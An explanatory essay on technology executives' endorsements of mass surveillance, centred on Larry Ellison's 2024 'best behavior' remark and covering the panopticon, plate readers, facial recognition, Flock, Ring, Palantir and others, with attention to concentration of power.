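# Technology executives' endorsements of mass surveillance and the risk of concentrated power

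## What does it mean to control people by watching them?

In September 2024 Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*.

The remark rests on the idea that people behave differently when they think someone may be watching. This is usually paired with a second idea, that whoever watches gains power over the people being watched. Both ideas are older than the camera, but they have become practical questions again because police forces and governments can now buy systems that record vehicles, faces and crowds and use artificial intelligence to search the recordings.

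### Terms

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about what people do, whether by human observers or computers. It becomes ubiquitous surveillance when linked cameras, sensors and databases record most public activity and much private activity. Social control means getting people to follow rules or norms, which can be done through law, force or the fear of being seen. Deterrence is a narrower form of social control that prevents offences by making detection and punishment more likely. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because someone may watch or punish them for it.

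Suppose a city puts a camera on a shopping street that is also on the usual route for protest marches. A burglar sees the camera, decides that the police would identify him, and doesn't break in. This is deterrence. A woman who had planned to join a lawful march also sees it, worries about her employer, and stays home. This is a chilling effect, because she has given up something the law allowed her to do. The city has exercised social control over both of them, though perhaps unintentionally in her case. If another burglar breaks in anyway and the police use the footage to trace him, the camera has helped solve the crime but did not deter it.

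The same surveillance equipment can watch a burglar and a protester. The law determines which of them is committing a crime, and a government can change the law. Once it bans a march, a woman's decision to stay home to avoid being watched counts as deterrence.

### The panopticon

The best-known account of control by watching is *Panopticon*, a series of letters that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote from Russia in 1787. They describe an "inspection-house" that his brother had designed. Bentham proposed it chiefly as a prison in which inmates could never tell whether anyone was watching them, though he thought the same plan would suit factories, hospitals and schools.

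The building is circular, with cells along the outer wall, the inspector's lodge in the middle, and an empty ring between them. Each cell has a window at the back that lights the whole cell and an open iron grating at the front, so the inspector can see everything inside. The prisoners cannot see him because blinds cover the lodge's windows and partitions inside it block the light that would show whether anyone was there. Bentham also proposed thin tin tubes to carry speech between the lodge and the cells, partly so that no prisoner would know when the inspector was busy with another. A building 100 feet across would have 48 cells to a story, and six stories would hold 288 people.

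Bentham reasoned that the inspector would ideally watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each prisoner to always believe he is being watched and to have no way to find out otherwise.

An inspector can deter prisoners more without watching them more if they cannot tell when he is looking. Suppose he looks into each cell for one minute in ten. If the prisoners can see him, they need to behave only during that minute. If they cannot, they face a one-in-ten chance of detection in every minute. Call that chance *p*, the loss from punishment *L* and the gain from breaking the rule *G*. A prisoner who weighs the odds will obey in all ten minutes if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, which here means that the loss must be more than ten times the gain.

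Bentham thought prisoners would keep believing they were watched only if they often were. He wrote that they would try small transgressions, then larger ones, and soon learn to tell whether the inspection was loose or strict. He therefore wanted the inspector to watch as much as possible. He also wanted the inspector's family to live in the lodge, because he expected that people with little else to look at would watch the cells for amusement.

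Bentham openly called the panopticon "a new mode of obtaining power of mind over mind". He also saw that such power needed a check. In his design, the head keeper could observe the junior staff as easily as the prisoners, and members of the public could walk in and observe the head keeper.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems used by states, uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's reading of Bentham's panopticon to explain how surveillance can make people comply before anyone has been punished. Nobody ever built a panopticon to Bentham's exact dimensions, according to *Virtual Reality Computer Model of Jeremy Bentham’s Panopticon* (2019), a Cambridge architecture project that reconstructed it digitally.

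Under Bentham's plan, the inspector had to be looking at the moment of the offence, but camera networks make recordings that someone can watch later. A person on camera therefore has to guess both whether anyone is watching now and whether anyone will ever want to see the footage.

### How today's systems work

A license plate reader is a camera that photographs every plate that passes it and stores the result in a database police can search. According to Seets (2026) in *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis, the technology began in Britain in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations. Lieberman (2026) describes how it works in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, written for Flock Safety, the leading American vendor. Software extracts the plate number from the photograph, along with details such as make and color, and adds the time and place. If the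 plate is on a "hot list", such as a list of stolen cars, the system sends an alert. Police can also search the stored records later using a partial plate or a rough description of the car.

One such photograph reveals little, but Seets explains that a network of readers can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks. Crowdsourced map data that Seets analyzed show more than 100,000 Flock plate readers in the United States. Some counties, including Harris County in Texas and Los Angeles County, have more than 3,000 plate readers of all makes, according to Jennings (2026) in *Where Flock cameras and other license plate readers are watching*.

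Lieberman writes that Flock deletes its records after 30 days unless the customer requires another period, and that its plate readers don't recognize faces or store drivers' names. Police can still look up a plate's registered owner elsewhere. Flock also sells cameras that do track individuals, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Lieberman says the plate-reading software is over 96 percent accurate, so a few readings in every hundred may be wrong. When a wrong reading matches a stolen car's plate, the system flags an innocent driver as a suspect.

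Facial recognition applies a similar method to people. Software converts the image of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from a watchlist of photographs of wanted people. It reports a match when the similarity between two lists exceeds a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and setting it lower means more wanted people are caught, but more innocent people are also stopped.

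London's Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition for six months in the borough of Croydon, with cameras on lampposts, staff monitoring from a distance and officers in the street to stop anyone the system matched. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force has since planned permanent cameras for Oxford Street, starting in December 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. Police can also search for faces in recorded footage. The same issue describes French police searching footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

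Video analytics software searches or classifies footage and raises alerts without a human viewer. It can pick out a person climbing a fence, or find every red truck that crossed a bridge on Tuesday. Re-identification follows one person from camera to camera, as Olvera (2024) explains in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*. Surveillance can also target minor offenses. Olvera describes mobile cameras and sensors in Singapore that can catch people littering, with AI handling the data.

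With drones, police can send a camera to an event instead of relying on one already being there. Police in Normal, Illinois, are trying out drones that fly to selected emergency calls, according to Crow's Nest. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that London's force also plans to use more drones. One company may supply the whole range of surveillance equipment. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* lists video cameras, drones, mobile security trailers and microphones that detect gunfire among Flock's products.

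When the databases holding these records are linked, an operator can use a plate number, a face or a name from one record to pull up the others. Sania and colleagues report that Flock's plate readers in the United States connect to the FBI's national database of crime records. Sfera, a system that lets Moscow metro passengers pay by showing their faces, draws on passport and local administration records. The most extensive example they describe is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It combines camera footage with medical, utility, location and communications data, and even records of second-hand car sales. An electricity bill that reveals little about a person's politics on its own may reveal a good deal when combined with their travel history and list of contacts.

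### What AI changes

For most of the history of video surveillance, the number of people available to watch the screens limited what cameras could do. A week has 168 hours, so a city with a thousand cameras records 168,000 hours of footage a week. A viewer who watches ten screens at once for a 40-hour week covers 400 of those hours. Watching everything would take 168,000 ÷ 400 = 420 full-time viewers, plus cover for illness and holidays.

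A person can manage about ten screens at most. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, cite an experiment on prison surveillance in which viewers detected 84 percent of suspicious events with nine monitors and 64 percent with sixteen. Control room operators have often had far more to watch. The same paper cites a survey of 11 control rooms that found between 27 and 520 cameras for each operator.

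Stainer and colleagues also fitted eye trackers to two police operators in Dundee, Scotland, where the control room received about 100 camera feeds and operators worked in pairs. Both operators spent more than 90 percent of their time looking at a single monitor, on which they called up one camera after another based on where they expected trouble at that hour. They watched nightclubs closely at night, for example, but seldom in the morning. Two people watching one feed each see about 2 percent of what 100 cameras record. If every operator watched one feed at a time, full coverage of the thousand-camera city would take 4,200 operators.

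Software removes this limit. It can process all thousand feeds day and night, and the city pays for computing instead of wages. But people still have to check the alerts, so a system that raises many false ones saves little labor. Suppose each check takes five minutes. If every camera raises one alert a week, two full-time employees can nearly keep up. If every camera raises one an hour, the city needs 350 employees, not far short of the 420 viewers it was trying to replace.

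The same shortage of attention limited other kinds of surveillance. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data. Ball (2026), who reported on Snowden's files for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency gathered more than it could analyze in real time, and that London filled with cameras whose footage nobody watched. Ball argues that existing language models could now combine such data and analyze it as it arrives.

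### Concentration of power

Power becomes concentrated when political, coercive or economic control shifts to fewer people who answer to fewer others. Scholars connect this with surveillance because watching a population used to take many people, and AI can do it with fewer. The economist Martin Beraja told Olvera in an interview that AI can supply the deterrent power of a patrol without a patrol force to pay or manage. Sania and colleagues add that when a central authority runs the system, fewer institutions can veto or restrain what it does.

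## What did Larry Ellison say about cameras and good behavior?

Ellison spoke on September 12, 2024, at Oracle's Financial Analyst Meeting, where executives take questions from people who advise investors. Oracle's page for the meeting (Oracle, 2024) lists him as chairman and chief technology officer and offers a replay of his 75-minute session, but no transcript. Several journalists transcribed parts of it, with small differences in wording. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* has the fullest version of the surveillance passage.

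Ellison spent most of the session on topics other than surveillance. According to *Oracle Chairman looks forward to a time of total surveillance* (Bicheno, 2024), he kept steering questions back to Oracle's products and talked most about AI, including robots that would work as nurses. Near the end, after another answer about healthcare, he began listing other uses of AI without being asked.

### The remarks in order

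Ellison began by saying Oracle could "absolutely lock down schools" with AI cameras that recognize anyone who doesn't belong on campus and immediately alert someone.

Ellison then said that Oracle's body camera cost $70, while a normal one cost "I don't know, $7,000". Oracle's is two lenses on a vest, connected to the smartphone the officer wears, so the $70 seems to leave out the phone.

Ellison described a camera that never stops recording. An officer who needs the bathroom asks Oracle for two minutes of privacy, and Oracle agrees to turn the camera off. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison said. The system keeps recording but seals that stretch of video, and nobody can open it without a court order. An hour's lunch with friends is handled the same way. Blaze Media's *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state* (2024) quotes him as saying "we will judge",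 as if Oracle would decide what to unseal. 404 Media's transcript has "a judge will order", which makes more sense because every version mentions the court order.

Ellison then brought up the death of Tyre Nichols, whom five Memphis police officers beat in January 2023, though he did not name Nichols. He said such a thing "can't happen" with Oracle's cameras because everyone at headquarters would see it on a screen. The police "would be on their best behavior", he said, because "we're constantly watching and recording everything that's going on". He then famously added, "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting" everything.

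He then immediately returned to the subject of the police, mentioning the cameras on their cars. He also returned to the beating in Memphis, saying AI would have recognized it, set off an alarm and notified the chief of police. "Every police officer is going to be supervised at all times," he said, and AI would report any problem to the sheriff, the chief or whoever else needed to take control.

He finished with drones, which he said could follow a fleeing car, so police would not need high-speed chases. A drone could also spot a forest fire and drop down to look for a person nearby, who might have lost control of a campfire or committed arson. Bicheno reports that Ellison closed by saying AI would make the world "a better place".

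### Which citizens, and whose cameras?

The sentence about citizens therefore comes in the middle of a passage about supervising the police. Ellison may have meant only people recorded by police cameras, such as a driver who sees an officer's body camera at a traffic stop, or he may have meant everyone. The technology news site The Register, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Ellison Declares Oracle 'All In' On AI Mass Surveillance*, found it unclear whether he meant body cameras or public security cameras. Slashdot commenters argued for both interpretations.

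The transcript doesn't settle which reading is right. The sentences on either side of the remark all concern police officers and police cars, which favors the narrow reading. But the wider reading has some support, because Ellison spoke of recording "everything that's going on" and, within the same few minutes, described cameras in schools and drones over roads and forests.

Even the narrow reading involves a lot of recording. If 500 officers each work an eight-hour shift with cameras that never stop, they send back 4,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 50 people on eight-hour shifts, each viewing ten screens at once. Ellison said AI would do the watching instead. The cameras would also record everyone the officers walked past, most of whom would have no dealings with the police that day.

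Ellison's phrase "best behavior" covers more than deterring offenses, because people on their best behavior also avoid things that are legal but frowned upon. In Police1's *AI in policing*, Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Alliance, Nebraska, agreed with much of what Ellison said about AI but warned of a "fine line" between promoting best behavior and creating a chilling effect.

### Who would hold the footage?

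404 Media points out that under this plan a private company, Oracle, and not a public police department, would hold and analyze the video. Ellison said the system transmits video "back to headquarters", apparently meaning police headquarters. Bicheno describes the cameras as always connected to Oracle's cloud. Both descriptions can be true if Oracle stores the video and runs the software while police commanders receive the alerts. In the transcribed passage, Ellison did not say who would own the recordings, how long Oracle would keep them, or whether its software would keep analyzing video during a bathroom break, when the recording is sealed.

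Bentham wanted the public to be able to walk into his prison and observe the head keeper. In Ellison's account, the only outsider is a judge, who decides when someone may look at an officer's private moments, and nobody supervises the police chief or Oracle.

Many police departments let members of the public ask an officer to stop recording, Lukens wrote, and officers would erode people's trust if they agreed but the camera only appeared to turn off. He also doubted the plan for schools, because some schools have policies against recording children and police cannot always use footage from schools that do have cameras.

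The Memphis example depends on a stronger claim than the rest. An alert can stop a beating only if someone with authority reads it and steps in within minutes. Otherwise the system has to deter officers, who would hold back because they expect their chief to see and punish them. Ellison offered no evidence that either would happen reliably, and both Lukens and 404 Media cite research that found no consistent effect of body cameras on police behavior.

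### Prediction, sales pitch and approval

Much of the passage is a sales pitch. Ellison was speaking to an audience whose opinion affects Oracle's share price, and he described a body camera that Oracle already sells, quoted its price and compared it with the competition. Just before he said "we" were constantly recording, he had used "we" to mean the company that redesigned the camera. Hetzner likewise presents the remarks as describing a business opportunity, in which Oracle would help authorities analyze video from millions of cameras.

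Ellison's sentence about citizens is also a prediction that people will behave well because of constant recording. He did not call for a law requiring anyone to be on camera or say that Oracle had a contract to record the general public.

Ellison plainly approved of what he predicted. He offered the cameras as a remedy for police brutality and the drones as a remedy for dangerous car chases, and he listed better-behaved citizens alongside these benefits. He mentioned no drawbacks. His approval is most explicit for supervising the police, which many critics of surveillance also want. His approval of supervising citizens has to be inferred from that list of benefits, but the inference is fairly safe.

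Oracle could have cleared up what he meant. Hetzner asked the company for clarification that week and got no response.

### How the quotation traveled

The first report, Business Insider's *Billionaire Larry Ellison says a vast AI-fueled surveillance system can ensure* (2024), left out the sentence about the police being on their best behavior. It also moved the line about citizens after the lines about supervising every officer and reporting problems, all within one pair of quotation marks. In 404 Media's transcript, the line about citizens comes first. Business Insider's order makes it the conclusion of the whole argument, although Ellison mentioned citizens in passing and then returned to the police.

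The same article listed doorbell cameras and security cameras among the devices that AI would watch, but neither appears in the passage that 404 Media transcribed. A year later, *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’* (Ma, 2025) repeated both examples and the rearranged quotation. Ma revived the remark because Oracle was about to join the purchase of TikTok's American business and oversee the app's algorithm and security. Oracle did not immediately respond to Ma either.

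Some reports, including Bicheno's and the Register report on Slashdot, printed both sentences in order. 404 Media took care with the transcript but put only the line about citizens beneath its headline, and it called Ellison "Oracle CEO". He had given up that job in 2014, and Oracle's page for the meeting lists Safra Catz as chief executive. The error doesn't change the meaning of the remark, but it wrongly suggests that Ellison was running the company day to day when he made it.

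The remark also appears in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Oracle's Larry Ellison Advocates AI-Powered Mass Surveillance* (2024), classes it as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, and notes that no harm had yet occurred. An AI system wrote the entry, and a notice on the page warns against treating it as the OECD's official view, so it does not show that the OECD condemned Ellison.

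By 2026, some coverage had reversed the quotation's meaning. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* presented it as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy" and described Ellison as "clearly concerned" about new surveillance technology. Nothing in the transcript supports this. Pastor's *Larry Ellison Believes That ‘Big Brother’ and Mass Video Surveillance With AI* came much closer with a headline in which Ellison calls such surveillance "a good thing", although he didn't use those words.

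### The identity card of 2001

Ellison had been making related proposals for more than twenty years. On September 21, 2001, ten days after the attacks on New York and Washington, he told the San Francisco television station KPIX that Americans needed a national identity card with a photograph and a digitized thumbprint. In a longer extract from the interview, preserved by the technology and politics mailing list Politech (2001), he describes a traveler at an airport who puts the card in a reader and a thumb on a scanner so that a database can confirm the traveler's identity. He said Oracle would provide the software "absolutely free".

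The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss* (2001) said that Ellison was looking after his shareholders by creating a new market when existing ones were weak. Judging by the published quotations, the word "compulsory" was the headline writer's. According to Glassman's *A National I.D. Card?* (2001), Ellison wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article in October 2001 that the country did not need "one national I.D. card". He wanted voluntary cards, with stricter searches for people who did not carry one. Glassman supported the idea but called this "a little disingenuous", since anyone who wanted to avoid the hassle would have to get a card.

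Ellison cared more about the database than the ID card. In a recording on *National ID at the Crossroads*, a page by the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, he says the government has "too many databases". His article proposed merging them into "a single national file".

For *Silicon Valley's Spy Game*, Rosen (2002) interviewed Ellison at his California home about the plan. By then, it called for cards that would be optional for citizens and mandatory for foreigners. Ellison's model was Oracle, which had merged 130 customer databases into one and, he said, saved a billion dollars a year. The software would be free, but Oracle would charge for upgrades and maintenance.

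Rosen asked whether the system would keep people off planes for falling behind on alimony. Ellison said no, but added that if a system built to catch terrorists also caught "mere bank robbers and deadbeat dads", he would consider that good. He called the legal limits on sharing data between government agencies "absurd". Congress had passed the most important of them in 1974 to stop presidents from searching records for dirt on protesters, as Richard Nixon had wanted to. Ellison said nobody had given him a substantive example of how the government would misuse the database, and that "privacy is already gone". Asked about the next 20 years, he predicted a global database run on Oracle's software and said "we're going to track everything".

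The federal government did not take up the plan for a national ID card. Ellison lobbied the attorney general, Senator Dianne Feinstein and the CIA, which had been Oracle's first customer. But the White House said it was not considering a mandatory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National ID Card System Failing to Attract Supporters*. Feinstein limited her own bill to noncitizens entering the country. Civil liberties groups and many conservatives opposed a national card.

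### From the NSA to a national database for AI

In August 2013, two months after Snowden's revelations, the television host Charlie Rose asked Ellison about the National Security Agency's surveillance. Ellison called it "great" and "essential" for preventing attacks like that year's Boston Marathon bombing, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Tech tycoon Larry Ellison on NSA surveillance*. He argued that credit card companies had collected such data long before the agency did, and that voters could replace a government whose surveillance they disliked. Nextgov's *Larry Ellison, NSA Database Supplier, Approves of NSA Surveillance* (2013) pointed out that the agency was an Oracle client, which the broadcast had not mentioned.

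Rose also asked Ellison where he would draw the line. Ellison said he would object if the government used surveillance for "political targeting", with Democrats going after Republicans or the reverse. This is the clearest limit he has put on record, and it concerns how a government uses the data, since he did not object to collecting it.

Ellison returned to the idea of a single national file in February 2025, when he spoke with the former British prime minister Tony Blair at a conference in Dubai. The organizers' account, World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), quotes him urging countries to "unify all national data" in a database that an AI model can easily use. He wanted it to include health records, genomic data and information about farms, borders and utilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, reports his complaint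 that a government has to consult 3,000 databases to learn about its own country. Quiroz-Gutierrez objects that putting everything in one place could embolden hackers, and notes that two months earlier American officials had blamed China for a breach of the Treasury Department.

In 2001 Ellison justified the merged database as a defense against terrorists. In Dubai he promised better healthcare, bigger harvests and less fraud, and neither account has him mentioning cameras or anyone's behavior. He also said each country should keep its data in data centers on its own soil, which would mean building more of them. Later that year, he again talked about biometric identification in a keynote at an Oracle conference. A summary of the keynote, *Oracle at AI World 2025*, lists biometric security as a replacement for passwords and a way to prevent credit card fraud.

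## Have other technology executives said the same?

Several other technology executives have promoted or defended large surveillance systems, but hardly any have said, as Ellison did, that constant recording will make citizens behave. Some executives predict that surveillance will spread, some promise that it will reduce crime, and others dismiss privacy as lost or unnecessary. The smallest group praises compliance itself, welcoming better behavior from people who are being recorded, whether or not those people would otherwise have broken a law.

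These claims commit a speaker to different things. An executive who predicts more surveillance may dread it. One who promises that surveillance will reduce crime may only want fewer burglaries, and crime figures can help show whether the promise came true. But one who praises surveillance for making people comply is saying that it is good for ordinary people to feel watched.

### Promising less crime

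Garrett Langley, who cofounded Flock Safety in 2017 and runs it, has made the most ambitious promises. The company's website displays the words "Eliminate crime in your community". In a podcast by Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, Langley said Flock's mission was "to guarantee safety". He argued that people who feel unsafe don't start families or businesses, so a society's decline begins with crime.

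In July 2026 Langley explained his plans to Joel Feder, a journalist whom Flock cameras had recently tracked for several days as a suspected car thief. Feder was innocent, but police in Plymouth, Minnesota, had surrounded him and his wife. Feder (2026) reports in *Flock CEO Wants Its Cameras in Every One of America’s 17,000 Cities* that Langley said Flock was in 7,000 cities and that he wanted to reach all 17,000. Langley's model was San Francisco, where Flock had installed hundreds of plate readers, along with drones and software for the police. He said it had become one of the safest cities in America, and he wanted crime everywhere to be "so hard that people just choose not to do it". He did not compare San Francisco with any city that had gone without the cameras, so his example does not show whether they caused its improvement.

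Flock's network has grown quickly. In the podcast, recorded about eight years after he founded the company, Langley put it at about 5,000 cities and counties. It had more than 80,000 cameras according to a *Forbes* profile excerpted in HSToday's *AI Startup Flock Thinks It Can Eliminate All Crime In America*. By spring 2026 it had more than 130,000 in 49 states, according to Common Dreams, and Flock had contracts with 7,000 law enforcement agencies, or 40 percent of the national total. That implies a total of about 17,500 agencies, so Langley's 17,000 "cities" are probably places with their own police force. The crowdsourced map that Seets analyzed shows fewer Flock cameras, presumably because volunteers have not found them all.

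Langley profits from each new customer. The *Forbes* profile estimated Flock's 2024 sales at $300 million and reported that investors valued the company at $7.5 billion. Although Flock is known for its police work, Langley said in the podcast that its top customers by revenue were private companies. He also described its first government contract, with Jersey Village, a Houston suburb of about 5,000 people. The police chief asked the city council for 50 cameras, almost one for every corner, and said they would cost nearly the same as one more officer. The chief then moved the money from salaries to technology.

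Langley said there is "an American way to be safe" that respects civil liberties, and that Flock had designed its data retention, auditing and transparency accordingly. He didn't describe the rules in the podcast. He told Feder that Flock would expand "while maintaining our local societal norms", which leaves each community to set limits that could differ widely.

Jamie Siminoff, the founder of the Amazon-owned home camera company Ring, made a similar promise in private. In October 2025 Ring launched Search Party, which uses AI to search footage from a neighborhood's linked cameras for a lost dog. According to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*, Siminoff then told all of Ring's employees in an email that the company had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs" and that it or features like it would grow to "zero out crime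 in neighborhoods". Search Party drew only some attention at launch. The backlash came after Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl, and the email leaked after that.

According to Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026), Ring responded that Siminoff had been describing the long-term potential of many "customer-controlled features and technologies", and that no single feature was designed to eliminate crime. It also said Search Party did not process human biometrics or track people. Ring denied having a specific plan to track people but did not disown the goal of zeroing out crime.

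The safeguards Ring cited protect camera owners, who can opt out of Search Party and decide whether to share footage. But Ring turns the feature on by default, and passers-by cannot opt out. Police can also ask residents for footage through another Ring feature, Community Requests.

Ring's network is harder to measure than Flock's because households own the cameras, and Ring did not say in its reply how many take part in Search Party. A kidnapping in Tucson, Arizona, gives some idea of its reach. After 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her home in early 2026, someone used the Ring network to report video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away.

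Siminoff told Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*, that police might have solved the case if Guthrie's house had had more cameras, and that the case showed the importance of "systems like Ring". The house did have a doorbell camera, made by Google, which recorded a masked, armed person tapping it and then covering the lens with foliage. The camera supplied what Siminoff called the best evidence in the case, but it did not deter the intruder.

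### Palantir and the promise of precision

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software that combines and searches its customers' data. Palantir has no camera network comparable to Flock's, so its size is better measured by its revenue, which was $4.48 billion in 2025. Karp has mainly promised to stop terrorists. In a 2009 interview, described in 1440's *Watch a rare early interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp*, he presented Silicon Valley entrepreneurs as key to that effort. He later said in an interview published by the World Economic Forum that Palantir was founded to find adversaries with the methods the payments company PayPal had used against fraud, while respecting data protection norms.

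Searching records for signs of bad behavior is different from making people behave well. A fraud detector works best on people who don't know what it checks for, whereas Bentham's inspector needed the prisoners to know about him. Karp's product could therefore help catch a bomber without changing anyone else's conduct, as long as the search stays narrow.

In Axios' *Palantir CEO rejects surveillance-state fears* (2025), Karp defends using "pattern of life" surveillance, which reconstructs a person's routine and contacts, on suspected terrorists and pedophiles. He says extending it to normal citizens would be "surveillance of the kind that no one wants", which is close to the opposite of Ellison's remark. Karp also acknowledged Palantir's interest in the problem, saying, "We are monetizing the fact that these decisions are difficult."

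Karp defends the software by arguing that governments that fail to prevent attacks now will trample on civil liberties more severely later, and that better analysis reduces the need to collect data on everyone. Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman and cofounder, made the second argument to Fortune, saying the government had been collecting more data than it could analyze and could "end indiscriminate surveillance" if it made sense of what it had. Karp called this "protecting civil liberties through the use of software".

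Thiel's argument could also work in reverse. An agency that can't analyze most of what it collects has little reason to collect more, but once software makes all of it useful, every additional database becomes worth having. Which effect is stronger depends on the law and on what the agency wants, and Palantir controls neither.

Critics have pressed Karp on this since May 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that Palantir would play a central role in a White House plan to share more data between federal agencies. According to The Intercept (2025), Karp dismissed the report and said that Palantir was "the last platform" anyone would pick to "unlawfully surveil people". Because he said "unlawfully", his denial doesn't cover legal surveillance. In an interview carried by the public broadcaster PBA, Karp's biographer said the company's pitch was more than 20 years old. The pitch is that the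 software helps law enforcement find "the bad guys" and that the company takes great care to guard everyone else's privacy.

### The Palantir manifesto

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto on X. It came from *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, and the post had 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Critics called the manifesto evidence of "techno-fascism" (DW, *Palantir*, 2026).

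Most of the manifesto concerns war and national character. Palantir argues that Silicon Valley has a moral duty to help defend the United States and that the country should consider bringing back military service. It predicts that someone will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, and that "hard power in this century will be built on software". It also wants Germany and Japan to rearm, and it calls some cultures "dysfunctional and regressive". Moynihan's *Power without accountability* quotes many of the points at length and observes that they fit the company's financial interests, since an AI arms race would bring Palantir more business than AI regulation would.

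Palantir's manifesto refers to surveillance of citizens mainly by implication. Moynihan thinks Palantir favors a role for Silicon Valley in policing domestic crime. If he is right, that part of the manifesto belongs with the promises of less crime. None of the points he quotes praises people for behaving well under observation. In one of them, Palantir defends privacy for the powerful, complaining that the "ruthless exposure of the private lives of public figures" keeps talented people out of government.

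### Predicting surveillance

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted surveillance and promised that it would prevent crime. In October 2016, he spoke by video link to the Communist Party commission that oversees law enforcement and to 1.5 million police officers. The commission posted the speech on its official WeChat account. South China Morning Post's *Remember Tom Cruise in Minority Report?*, a Bloomberg report based on the posted text, quotes Ma as saying that China's legal and security system "will also face change" in the age of big data. Caixin's *Alibaba's Jack Ma Urges Security Authorities to Use Big Data* (2016) reports that he asked what "we" can do beforehand to prevent crimes.

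*Why Alibaba Founder Jack Ma Is Cozying Up With China's Cops* (Cendrowski, 2016) describes two examples Ma gave. Ma said that police once had to follow pickpockets around all day, but if a pickpocket pays electronically, they can see that he has ridden 50 buses in one day and is therefore suspicious. Buying a pressure cooker, a clock, steel balls or gunpowder may be normal, he added, but someone who buys all of them at once may be building a bomb.

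In both examples, the police act on a prediction from patterns in data before they have evidence of an offense, and the suspect may not know that anyone is watching. Because criminals are rare, such predictions can flag many more innocent people than criminals. Suppose a city has 5 million bus passengers, of whom 500 are pickpockets, and a rule like Ma's flags 80 percent of the pickpockets and only one in every 1,000 honest passengers. The police would get a list of 400 pickpockets and about 5,000 innocent people.

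Alibaba stood to gain from the idea. Cendrowski notes that its payment service, Alipay, was China's most popular and that bus passengers in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, could use it. Alibaba could also sell cloud computing to the police to sort their data. Ma did not directly offer Alibaba's records. A spokeswoman said that using data to prevent and detect crime could "protect the people" and make society more efficient.

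Eight days before the talk, Hangzhou had launched City Brain, a traffic management system built on Alibaba's AI. 李 (2016) reported in *杭州城市数据大脑发布 用人工智能治理城市* that the system had raised traffic speeds by up to 11 percent in a trial on some roads. Its backers expected to add data on energy and water, and eventually to build an AI that could govern the city. Alibaba was thus already selling a city government the kind of analysis that Ma recommended to the police.

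Ma proposed no safeguards in the published extracts of the speech. Jason Ng, a researcher at the Canadian internet research group Citizen Lab, told Bloomberg that without transparency, oversight and clear boundaries, officials could use the technology to identify people who disagree with them. In Citizen Lab's *Jason Q. Ng on Ali Baba CEO’s big data surveillance endorsement* (2016), he suggests that Ma wanted to stay in the government's favor and saw a business opportunity. Ma was addressing officials with power over his company, so the speech is weak evidence of what he privately wanted.

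### Dismissing privacy

The best-known dismissal of privacy came in 1999, when Scott McNealy, chief executive of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told reporters that consumer privacy was a "red herring". "You have zero privacy anyway," he said. "Get over it." According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sun Microsystems CEO Scott McNealy*, the reporters had asked whether Jini, a technology Sun had just launched for connecting devices over a network, put users' privacy at risk. McNealy was dismissing an objection to Sun's product, and his remark had nothing to do with crime.

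He later made a fuller argument in the *Washington Post*, writing that "absolute privacy is a disaster waiting to happen". LinuxSecurity summarizes his examples: a doctor needs a patient's medical records, and rescuers need to know where a car has crashed. In both cases, sharing information helps the person it describes.

McNealy did not extend this tolerance to governments. Years later he told Computerworld that he didn't mind Google or AT&T holding his data, because he could switch to a competitor. But he said there is "only one DMV", the state office that licenses drivers. It scared him "to death" that the National Security Agency or the tax authorities might know about his personal life and how he voted. Ellison, by contrast, had wanted to give the government a single national file.

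McNealy's safeguard was competition, which works only when the people whose data a company holds are also its customers. A driver who dislikes Flock can't switch to another company's plate reader, because the city chooses the supplier. The distinction he drew between companies and governments also doesn't hold when police can search a company's records.

Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, was asked in a CNBC program broadcast on December 3, 2009, whether people should treat Google as their most trusted friend. According to eWeek's *Google and the Schmidt-Schneier Privacy Duel*, he replied that if people want to keep something secret, perhaps they "shouldn't be doing it in the first place". He added that search engines keep records for some time, and that the Patriot Act, an American counterterrorism law, could allow the authorities to obtain them.

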